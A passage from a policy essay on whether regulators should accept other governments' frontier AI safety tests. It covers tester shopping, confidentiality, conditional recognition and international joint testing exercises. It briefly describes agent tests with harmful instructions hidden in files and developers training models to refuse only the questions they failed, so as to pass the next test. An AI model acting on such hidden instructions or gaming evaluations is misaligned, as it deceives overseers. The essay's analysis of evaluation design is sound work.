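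However, a reviewer can see and report only what the owner of the secrets allows. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on missing evidence. An accepting regulator should want at least those two freedoms for its reviewer. Readers still had to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, even though METR said much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

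Security clearance would be a further problem with government tests. A European reviewer would need British clearance to review a weapons test, and Britain could refuse it. A cleared reviewer could tell the AI Office that the elicitation was weak, but might not be able to say why.

Staff exchanges have similar limits, though they give a visitor time to learn how the testers work. An AI Office engineer who spent a year in London would know whether her British colleagues were careful and could better judge their later summaries. But UK AISI's need-to-know groups might keep her away from the test Brussels cared about, and she would probably have to promise not to discuss what she saw, so she could reassure her own managers but not testify before the European Parliament.

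### Secret tests at home

Supporters of recognition can reply, largely correctly, that domestic tests are often secret too. The European Commission's rules on access to the file exclude its own internal documents and those of its scientific panel, and the outside experts it appoints to evaluate models must keep what they learn confidential. A scientist in Lyon may therefore learn no more about a test in Brussels than about one in London. American citizens can't read the results of their government's classified tests either.

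A domestic body can usually force a domestic tester, but not a foreign one, to hand over its records. The EU's General Court can order the Commission to produce documents, and can examine security-sensitive ones without showing them to the other side, but it has no such power over UK AISI. In the United States, Congress can subpoena CAISI's records and federal judges can read classified evidence in private. A state government, however, would find federal test records nearly as hard to obtain as British ones.

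A power to compel disclosure can improve tests even if nobody uses it, because testers who know a judge may one day read their notes have a reason to keep good ones. The power is less useful where judges and legislators have no experts to help them understand what they obtain.

The EU could also partly work around a British refusal. The AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents, and UK AISI aims to report its findings to developers before they release a model. The AI Office might therefore get from OpenAI some of what the UK would not send, but not everything, because UK AISI does not want to reveal its full testing methodology to developers either.

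## The objection that developers would choose the most lenient tester

If the EU accepted test results from five governments, a developer could choose the most lenient of the five, or try them in turn and report only the test it passed. A regulator that doesn't know how another government ran a test may also not know whether the developer tried other tests first.

*The Safe Harbor Trap* accused OpenAI of regulatory arbitrage in 2025, but no developer is known to have shopped among government testers. The evidence on how shopping for a tester works comes from pollution audits and medical devices.

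Developers could shop for leniency in three ways. One is to choose a lenient tester, such as an institute that applies the same standard as the others but puts less effort into elicitation. Another is to choose a lenient standard, since even an honest and skilled tester will pass most models if the rules require little. A developer whose model was dangerously persuasive, for example, would rather be tested against CAISI's list of risks, which leaves out manipulation, than against the EU Code's. The third is to go from one tester to the next until one makes a mistake in the developer's favour, which works even if every tester is equally strict.

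### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each of n recognised testers wrongly passes a dangerous model with probability q, their errors are independent, and the developer keeps its failures private. Each tester catches the model with probability 1 − q, so all n catch it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one passes it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each of five testers wrongly passes 10% of dangerous models (q = 0.1), a developer who tries all five will get a pass for 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, of them. To bring that down to 10%, each tester would have to cut its own error rate to about 2%.

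Real testers would share some of their mistakes. UK AISI and CAISI have tested models together, and every tester will miss a dangerous ability if nobody has yet thought of the prompt that brings it out. If all five always made the same mistakes, trying the other four would leave a developer's chance of a pass at 10%. The table includes a case in between, where the testers all give the same answer half the time and err independently otherwise.

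| Testers available to the developer | Chance that a dangerous model gets a pass |
|---|---|
| One | 10% |
| Five, with identical errors | 10% |
| Five, giving the same answer half the time | 25% |
| Five, with independent errors | 41% |
| Five, with independent errors, one of which passes half of all dangerous models | 67% |

Shared errors protect against shopping, but they also make a second test less useful as a check on the first.

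Disclosure of failures helps by letting the regulator weigh the whole record. Suppose it thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and testers pass 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A pass at the first attempt lowers the chance to 2.7%. If the developer may have tried up to five testers and hidden any failures, a pass lowers it only to 9.3%. If the regulator learns that four testers failed the model before a fifth passed it, and their errors are independent, the chance is

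(0.2 × 0.9^4 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1^4 × 0.9) = 99.5%.

But the regulator must be free to act on what it learns. If any recognised pass is legally enough, the developer still has a 41% chance of getting a dangerous model through, even though the regulator knows about the failed tests.

These figures assume that the model stays the same between tests. Regulators want developers to repair faults and try again, but a developer that only trains the model to refuse the questions it failed on has a better chance with the next tester than the formula gives. UK AISI doesn't currently issue passes, so a developer could only shop for leniency by collecting several institutes' reports and citing the most reassuring one.

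### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

The old system had formal safeguards. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. But a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

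The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly chose about half of 473 factories to follow new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

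Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest firms. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

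The trial can't show how much of this came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor, because the researchers changed how auditors were paid and checked at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that checking alone would have done little, since an auditor known to be lenient would still have won business. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors.

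### Europe's medical device certifiers

Under the EU's rules for medical devices, the maker of a medium- or high-risk device chooses among competing certifiers, known as notified bodies. National governments appoint and supervise these certifiers, and a certificate from any one of them lets the maker sell the device throughout the EU and in several neighbouring countries.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2012) counted 78 certifiers, known as notified bodies. It reported significant differences in how thoroughly they examined devices and how closely governments supervised them, and the certifiers themselves acknowledged differences. In one case, makers of a new type of catheter complained that a certifier had assessed their competitor's devices poorly. After a long investigation, the country responsible found that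 the certifier had not shown enough expertise and withdrew its authority to assess such devices. Until then, its certificates had the same legal force as any other certifier's. The case is evidence that weak certifiers existed, but it does not show how many manufacturers sought them out.

The system's best-known scandal is weaker evidence that manufacturers seek out lenient certifiers. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, apparently used industrial silicone for several years instead of the medical-grade silicone in its approved design, and harmed thousands of women around the world. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) notes that PIP hired its own certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland. But PIP was committing fraud, and a strict certifier that announced its visits in advance might have missed it too. Clinica's *Time to think again over EU scrutiny measure* argued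 that even a government-run approval process would not have prevented it.

The case did show how little a certifier had to do after issuing a certificate. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. They had to act only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. France's highest civil court later overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour. The court said a certifier faced with such evidence should inspect the devices, check the records of raw materials and visit unannounced, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). An AI developer could likewise pass a test with one version of a model and sell another, whichever tester it had chosen.

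### How a government differs from a hired certifier

The British government funds UK AISI, so the institute does not lose a customer when it reports that a model is dangerous. This removes the conflict of interest that did most to corrupt the Gujarat audits. But the institute depends on developers for access to their models, so it still has some reason not to offend them.

Governments also have motives that a hired auditor lacks. They may want AI companies to invest in their country, or their own companies to sell abroad. If the EU had to accept CAISI's verdicts, a lenient verdict would help an American company reach European customers, while Europeans bore much of the risk.

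A bad government tester would also be harder to remove or sue than a private one. The catheter certifier lost its authority after complaints from competitors, but the EU could hardly remove CAISI from a list of accepted testers without a diplomatic dispute. Women with PIP implants could sue TÜV Rheinland in a French court, whereas a foreign government is generally immune from lawsuits over its official acts.

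There are far fewer capable government testers than notified bodies. If two testers each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one passes it is 19%, or lower if they share errors. The 41% figure applies to a larger system that does not exist yet.

### The safe-harbour criticism of OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI asked California for a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. This one would have let developers choose a standard rather than a tester. *The Safe Harbor Trap* argues that OpenAI spoke of harmonisation but asked for substitution. Governments that harmonise their rules align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each still enforces its own law. Under substitution, complying with one set of rules automatically counts as complying with another. The essay adds that the EU Code requires less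 public disclosure than California's bill did. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI had also lobbied the European Commission to weaken the Code.

The accusation of arbitrage is only partly fair, because the EU's rules are broader than California's and the Code was not simply the easy option. The greater problem was that OpenAI wanted to let developers choose between the Code and a federal agreement. A developer with strong safeguards against weapons research but weak ones against manipulation would have chosen the federal agreement.

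In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched a coding model (Fortune, 2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the state can investigate such a claim. If signing the EU Code had satisfied SB 53, California would have had to leave the matter to the EU.

In 2026 the Illinois General Assembly considered a similar safe harbour, and this time the critics gave their names. *SB3444* (2026) would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet those conditions by agreeing to be bound by EU requirements or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreement had to give the agency access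 to the developer's models and let the government release information about its evaluations (PPC Land, 2026). This was better for the public than OpenAI's 2025 proposal because it at least required access for testing, but the developer's protection still did not depend on the results.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Elena Gurevich, a lawyer who works on AI, wrote that it reduced liability to "compliance rituals". Both objected mainly to the loss of liability, and might have objected just as much if Illinois had written the safety conditions itself. Their criticism is still relevant to arbitrage, because developers gain more from choosing a weak requirement when a state attaches more protection to it.

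OpenAI testified for the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI argued that inconsistent state rules could create friction without improving safety much. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee in May 2026 without a floor vote. In June OpenAI published its federal blueprint, which accepts liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the blueprint states this only as a principle, without a workable standard.

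### The California effect

Companies do not always look for the weakest rule. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the spread of strict rules. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than other states, and carmakers met them because they could not afford to lose the market. Other states later adopted California's limits. German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for American buyers, then supported stricter rules in Europe. The effect is strongest when a market is too large to give up and when making two versions of a product costs more than making one that meets everyone's rules.

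OpenAI has done something like this with its paperwork. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. It covers harmful manipulation, so on that point OpenAI followed the longer European list of risks for both jurisdictions.

OpenAI's commitments vary more than the single document suggests. It promises to update its report on a model if the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, but only for models that fall under the EU AI Act. It also promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the rules, but only in connection with the EU Code. It sets three levels of risk for hacking but none for manipulation, where it calls its work exploratory. Californians may benefit from the European duties anyway, since they mostly use the same models as Europeans.

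A company that already meets a strict rule may want its competitors to have to meet it too. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could be a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller developers. Kimura added that the safeguards might still be necessary. A regulator that wants the stricter rule anyway has little reason to care about OpenAI's motives.

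However, the California effect is a poor argument for accepting another government's tests. Carmakers built cleaner cars because they could not sell new cars in California that met only the looser federal limits. If the EU had to accept a pass from a more lenient government, a developer could enter the European market without meeting the European standard, and would have much less reason to follow that standard anywhere else.

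It also costs AI developers less than carmakers to treat markets differently. Training a separate model for each region would be very expensive, but varying the safeguards or launch date by region is not. For example, OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU almost three months later.

### Taking away the choice of tester

The most direct remedy is for the accepting regulator to choose the tester. In the last row of the table, one of the five testers passes half of all dangerous models, so a developer that knows which one it is and goes only there has a 50% chance of getting a dangerous model passed. If the regulator picks the tester at random and allows one attempt, the chance falls to 18%, the average of the five error rates. The Gujarat results support this remedy, although the researchers there also controlled the auditors' pay.

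Because there are so few government testers, a regulator might do better to name one in advance for each danger, such as UK AISI for biological weapons. But developers could then prepare for that institute's usual methods, and any weakness in its testing would affect every model. Choosing at random between even two testers would make preparation harder.

Neither method works without cooperation, because the EU cannot order a British institute to test a model and the institute cannot force a developer to provide one. The AI Office could respond to a refusal by evaluating the model itself. California has no such power, so it could only withhold whatever legal credit it gives for a test.

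### A register of every test begun

Disclosure has to cover tests that a developer abandons, or developers will withdraw their models when a test goes badly. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has rules of this kind. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must tell any new body about earlier applications that were refused or withdrawn. A notified body must also tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application.

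Medical research provides some evidence that registration changes what people report. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 had shown a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials and main outcomes in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the difference.

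An AI register could list just the model, the tester, the date and the type of risk, so it wouldn't reveal any dangerous test questions. Testers should make the entries, because developers have a reason to leave some out. Regulators could keep an entry confidential until the model's launch, to protect the developer's plans.

The main drawback of registering every test is that developers may voluntarily submit fewer models if each failure goes on record. A regulator that accepts foreign tests can limit this by giving credit only to tests from governments that register all of them, so that a developer has to risk a recorded failure to get a pass the regulator will accept. The register still won't show how often a developer has practised the tests on its own computers.

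### A common minimum standard

After the PIP scandal, the EU tried to raise the quality of its weakest certifiers. EUbusiness' *Improving the safety of medical devices* (2013) describes how the Commission clarified in September 2013 the criteria that certifiers had to meet and the tasks they had to perform in an audit. The Commission also made it mandatory for its own experts and experts from other countries to join national authorities in inspecting certifiers. It later concluded that these joint assessments had helped countries interpret the criteria in the same way. Swissmedic's *Intensified surveillance of medical devices* (2015) reports that some certifiers in Switzerland and elsewhere in Europe responded to the tougher requirements by giving up device certification. Europe had 78 certifiers and could spare a few, but if one of the few capable government AI testers dropped out, there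 might be nobody to replace it.

A minimum standard for AI tests would also be harder to write. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that no agreed methods exist for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with hacking and weapons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that frontier AI rules agree more on how to govern than on what to govern. Governments could therefore start by setting test procedures, such as how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and whether testers switch off its safeguards.

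A minimum standard does not stop developers from choosing the tester closest to it. If the recognised testers miss between 2% and 10% of dangerous models and developers can choose freely, a regulator should plan for a 10% miss rate, even if most testers are much better.

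## Recognition with conditions

A regulator can set its own conditions for recognising another government's tests and refuse any that don't satisfy them, even if the tester meets a common minimum. This is a reply to all three objections, because the conditions can leave the risk threshold to the accepting regulator, require testers to disclose their methods, and limit which testers a developer may use.

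No government is known to have set conditions for accepting another government's tests of frontier models. Two AI laws include parts of this approach, and the EU and the United States have tried it for other products, with mixed results.

### Setting the terms

If the AI Office wanted to use UK AISI's hacking tests, it would first define their scope. It might accept them only as evidence of what a model with its safeguards off can do against a simulated network, so a developer could not use them to show that the safeguards work.

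AI Office staff then assess the institute. They might read the logs of old tests, observe a new one, and ask who in the British government can change or delay a report.

The accepting government then sets conditions on method and disclosure. It could ask for at least ten attempts at each task, a token budget so large that extra tokens no longer help, and a record of every attempt. It should publish these conditions in advance, so that nobody can accuse it of inventing one to reject an unwelcome result.

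It also reserves some subjects for itself. Discrimination is an obvious one, since the British institute does not focus on bias.

Finally, the AI Office monitors the arrangement, and the institute must report changes to its methods or mandate, such as those made when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI.

A British test that met all these terms would give the AI Office a measurement, but the Office would still apply its own threshold. Chemicals regulators similarly accept foreign data but make their own decisions.

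### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

The AI Act already has a route for foreign assessors, set out on the European Commission's *Article 39* page. It applies to conformity assessment bodies, which are organisations that check products against legal requirements. A body from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country. It must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Those requirements include competent staff, confidentiality, and independence from the companies whose systems the body assesses.

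A laboratory in Toronto that qualified would check AI systems against European requirements, not Canadian ones. The EU would trust a foreign tester but keep its own standard, so the objection about risk thresholds would mostly disappear.

Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but don't themselves create duties. The European Commission's *Recital 127* page shows that lawmakers wanted the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. They based this on the EU's commitments under a World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade, so they saw foreign AI testing at least partly as a trade matter.

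Article 39 does not help a regulator that wants to accept UK AISI's results. It is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, such as AI that identifies people from their faces or forms part of a medical device. The rules for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter, which gives notified bodies no role in evaluating systemic risk. Even for high-risk systems the article has limited use, because the Act lets developers assess many of these systems themselves, including tools that screen job applicants.

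A foreign testing body also needs more than competence to have its results accepted. British laboratories tested products under EU law for decades. After Britain left the EU, it asked for mutual recognition of product testing in the 2020 trade talks. The EU refused because it did not want to give a former member that degree of access to its market, even though the laboratories were as competent as before.

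### California's clause on federal incident rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains a different kind of conditional recognition. It covers the duty to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting rules. The federal standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

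A developer that prefers the federal route declares that choice to the office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it follows the federal ones. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks California law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer.

The clause could even make a voluntary federal standard binding. Suppose CAISI published guidance on reporting incidents and California designated it. California could then penalize a large developer that chose this route but ignored the guidance, even though CAISI itself had no power to enforce it.

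The office must revoke a designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions. This partly answers Dorf's concern about laws that change when another government's rules change, since California would have to end the arrangement if Congress weakened a designated law too far. But the statute doesn't say how often the office must check the federal text or how quickly it must revoke a designation.

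The clause does less to keep California informed, because a federal rule can qualify even if it does not require developers to send their reports to the state. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which could omit incidents that developers reported only to a federal agency. Lawmakers could fix this by designating only rules under which the federal agency forwards each report to California.

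| | Article 39 of the AI Act | SB 53's incident clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator recognises | A foreign assessment body | A federal reporting rule |
| Scope | High-risk AI systems | Critical safety incidents |
| Whose standard applies | The EU's | The federal government's, if substantially equivalent or stricter |
| What stays outside | Systemic-risk evaluations of general-purpose models | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments |
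| Monitoring | Depends largely on the agreement | The state must revoke if the conditions are no longer met |

The clause applies only to California's law, so a designation would not by itself release a developer from its duties in New York or Illinois. Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI incidents for California to designate, so there is little evidence of how the clause works in practice.

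Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 lets a regulator accept another government's test of a frontier model. A law that did could take the assessment of the tester from Article 39 of the AI Act and the duty to revoke recognition from SB 53.

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

In May 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement that worked much like Article 39. Each side kept its own rules, but a European body could check a product against American rules and American authorities would accept the result, and vice versa. The agreement covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and inspections of medicine factories.

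The parts of the US-EU agreement on telecommunications and electromagnetic interference came into use, but the part on electrical safety did not. In American workplaces, much electrical equipment needs approval from a laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognised. European officials expected OSHA to accept laboratories that European governments had vouched for. OSHA insisted on examining each laboratory under its own procedure, and the EU eventually suspended this part of the agreement.

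The part on medical devices also stalled and never came fully into use. After a period of building confidence, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was supposed to use reports from European bodies on some devices, but it was slow to accept that those bodies could do the work.

American regulators had understandable reasons to hold back. Trade officials had negotiated the agreement, strongly encouraged by companies that wanted to pay for fewer tests. But if a badly tested machine electrocuted a worker, people would blame OSHA, which had gained little from the agreement. The same could happen with AI if trade negotiators, following Recital 127, agreed to recognise foreign tests and left the AI Office to deal with the consequences.

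### Inspecting medicine factories

The 1998 agreement's section on medicines also failed at first. The two sides allowed three years to assess each other's inspectorates, but the FDA did not finish in time. The later success is useful evidence because the same two governments tried the same thing twice.

In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to recognise foreign inspections. In 2014 FDA staff began observing EU countries' audits of one another's inspectorates, and European officials assessed the FDA in turn. In 2017 the two sides revised the medicines part of their mutual recognition agreement, and the new version took effect that November with eight EU countries. The FDA added others as it finished assessing them, and by July 2019 it had recognised all 28.

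The 1998 version of the agreement had also required assessment, so assessment alone can't explain the success. But this time the FDA could build on audits that European countries already carried out on one another, which let it see up close how the inspectorates worked without designing 28 reviews from scratch. It also had the legal authority to rely on what it found, and the regulators who would have to work under the agreement did the assessing themselves.

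Both sides also had more to gain. Much of the world's medicine production had moved to countries such as India and China, and neither regulator had enough inspectors to visit every factory. An inspector who didn't have to repeat the other regulator's visit to a factory in Ireland could go to a riskier factory elsewhere.

The agreement was also limited to factory inspections and left each regulator to decide whether to approve a medicine. At first it excluded vaccines and products made from blood plasma, where a manufacturing mistake can be especially dangerous.

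The AI Office could copy much of this. It could begin with one institute and one kind of test, send staff to observe, and add more institutes and tests later. But it would have to offer UK AISI something in return, because UK AISI gains little from having its tests accepted. The AI Office could share test results for models that it can compel developers to provide, if EU confidentiality rules allow it.

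The AI Office would find it harder to assess testers by their record. Suppose it gave UK AISI a set of models that researchers had secretly trained to have a dangerous ability, to see how many it caught. If the institute misses a fraction m of such models, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)^n. To be 95% confident that m is below 10%, the AI Office would need the institute to catch all of

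n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4,

or 29 models in practice. UK AISI had evaluated only 16 models by March 2025. If all 16 had been dangerous and it had caught every one, the AI Office could be 95% confident only that it missed fewer than 17%. A regulator would therefore have to judge AI testers mainly by watching how they work, as the FDA did with inspectors.

### Comparing results between institutes

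Medicine inspectors had decades of experience with written rules for factories. Governments have much less experience with AI testing, so a regulator needs to know whether two institutes that test the same model get the same result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has run three joint exercises since 2024 that help answer this.

In the pilot exercise in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used public tests of ordinary skills because they wanted to compare methods rather than look for dangers. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the scores they obtained.

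| Institute | School arithmetic, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning |

In the arithmetic test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 percentage points below the American one. The institutes compared their code and logs and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how much it could write. After they fixed this, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three-fifths of the errors it had first counted came from the test set-up, not the model.

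The gap in reading comprehension, by contrast, arose because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts and the Americans spent extra time improving theirs. The F1 score combines how much of a model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives. If a law had set an F1 threshold of 80, the model would have exceeded it only on the American test.

Sharing logs removed the arithmetic gap, which a technical fault had caused, but it would not have removed the reading gap, which arose because the institutes differed in how hard they tried to bring out the model's ability. A regulator therefore has to require a certain level of effort in this work, known as elicitation, as well as the sharing of logs.

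A February 2025 exercise tested models in several languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine of them, from Cantonese to Telugu. The institutes had written detailed guides for grading answers, but reviewers found room to disagree even within one language, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Two careful institutes could therefore grade the same answer differently.

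### The exercise on AI agents

For their third exercise, institutes from nine members of the network tested AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. They published the first results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's institute ran two unnamed models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others had a harmful instruction hidden in a file, and others were innocent but easy to mishandle. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23%.

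These figures are less precise than they look. If we treat the 156 tasks as a random sample, a pass rate of 46% in one language has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

Grading also caused trouble. Human reviewers and two other models graded every task. One model disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The models were usually more lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the grading models classified the request as innocent.

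A lenient grading model can change a verdict. Suppose human graders would pass an agent on 46% of tasks, and the model passes it on those and another 23%. The pass rate would be 69% instead of 46%. A regulator that accepts foreign tests should therefore ask for human grades on a random sample of tasks, and for the rate at which the model disagrees with them.

The other part of the exercise tested hacking. The AI Office, UK AISI and an Australian team ran two open models, which they called E and F, on two public sets of challenges. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. Each team changed some settings and kept the others constant.

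| Setting the teams changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to reason | None significant |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | None significant |
| Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens | Almost none |
| Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random | Model E did worse; Model F changed little |
| Choice of challenge set | The largest effect of all |

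The teams could vary several settings without changing the scores much, which is encouraging for recognition. But both models were so weak at Cybench that they may have had little ability for better settings to reveal. UK AISI warned that a low token limit could hold back more capable models. Its later test of Claude Mythos Preview supports this, since that model was still improving at 100 million tokens.

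The number of attempts also affects what a result means. On 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. One institute could correctly report 30% and another 97%, so the accepting regulator has to say which figure it wants.

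The exercise also gives regulators a good reason to require the full report instead of relying on a summary. In UK AISI's online summary, the model that became less accurate as the temperature rose is Model F, but in the full report by Seah and colleagues it is Model E. A regulator that used the summary to choose settings would have adjusted the wrong model, though the error probably did no harm.

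Smaller groups of institutes have continued this work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data during ordinary tasks. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to disagreement about a task and its context, which affects both human and automated grading.

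None of the three network exercises covered biological weapons or an unreleased frontier model. They show that institutes can make their results agree on public tests when they share code and logs. They provide much less evidence about secret tests, where institutes may be unable to share either.

### What the institutes have agreed on

Regulators can take some of their conditions from NAAIMES's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that testers always score outputs in the same way, but allows them to vary their prompts when they want to find the most a model can do. Testers who improve a prompt over several rounds should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the result. In its terms, the AI Office could require identical scoring, let testers choose their prompts, and ask for the record of prompt changes.

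The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for dangerous models. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to get round safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person with a task, and the interpretation of results. For instance, it does not cover the Zero Energy test of OpenAI's models. According to the AI Security Institute, the members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents.

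The members have found it harder to agree on disclosure. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they agreed evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but had not settled what information to share or how flexible a reporting template should be.

Canada's AI safety institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department (ISED), that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. It would still let them withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about weapons and methods for getting round safeguards. A regulator accepting another government's tests could likewise ask for full logs of ordinary tests and a fixed list of facts about sensitive ones, such as the number of attempts.

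The AI Office could also hold a foreign government's test to the standard it already applies to developers' tests. NAAIMES notes that the EU Code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and internally sound, and to produce results that hold outside the test.

### The AI Office's criteria for outside evaluators

The AI Office has begun to work out how to assess testers. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system for outside evaluators to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the system would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the danger they are testing for, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational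 influence. The experts liked the proposal overall but raised concerns, and the AI Office may still change it.

The AI Office designed this system for evaluators that developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) states that the workshop would not cover requirements for the independent experts the Commission itself may appoint. The call doesn't mention foreign government institutes, so the AI Office would have to extend the system to them before using it as a condition of recognition.

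The criteria for qualifications would need little change, because a test for biological weapons requires the same skills in London as in Brussels. The criteria for independence would need more change. UK AISI and CAISI would probably both score well on independence from developers, since governments fund and manage them, but the main concern about CAISI is influence from its own government. The AI Office could add a criterion that testers be free to publish findings their own government dislikes. Britain and the United States might reasonably ask whether the AI Office, as part of the Commission, would meet that criterion itself.

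A US state would have more trouble assessing a foreign institute, because it has few experts who could judge whether the testers were good. California could use the AI Office's scores, but it would then rely on a second foreign government to decide whether to trust the first. It could more easily check things that require little expertise, such as whether a test report gives the number of attempts and whether the testers supplied their logs.

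## Keeping the right to retest

A regulator that accepts a foreign test may later doubt it. For example, UK AISI might report that a model can't break into a simulated company network, and a month later a security researcher might get the same model to do it. If the regulator has reserved a right to retest, it can run its own tests on the model even after using the British result.

This right partly answers all three objections. The regulator can look for dangers that the foreign testers ignored, find out how a model behaves without needing to see anyone else's prompts, and make it riskier for developers to pick a lenient tester. Its value depends on what triggers a retest, who pays, how long it may take, and whether the model stays on sale in the meantime. The EU already has a power of this kind over general-purpose models, although legislators did not write it specifically for foreign tests.

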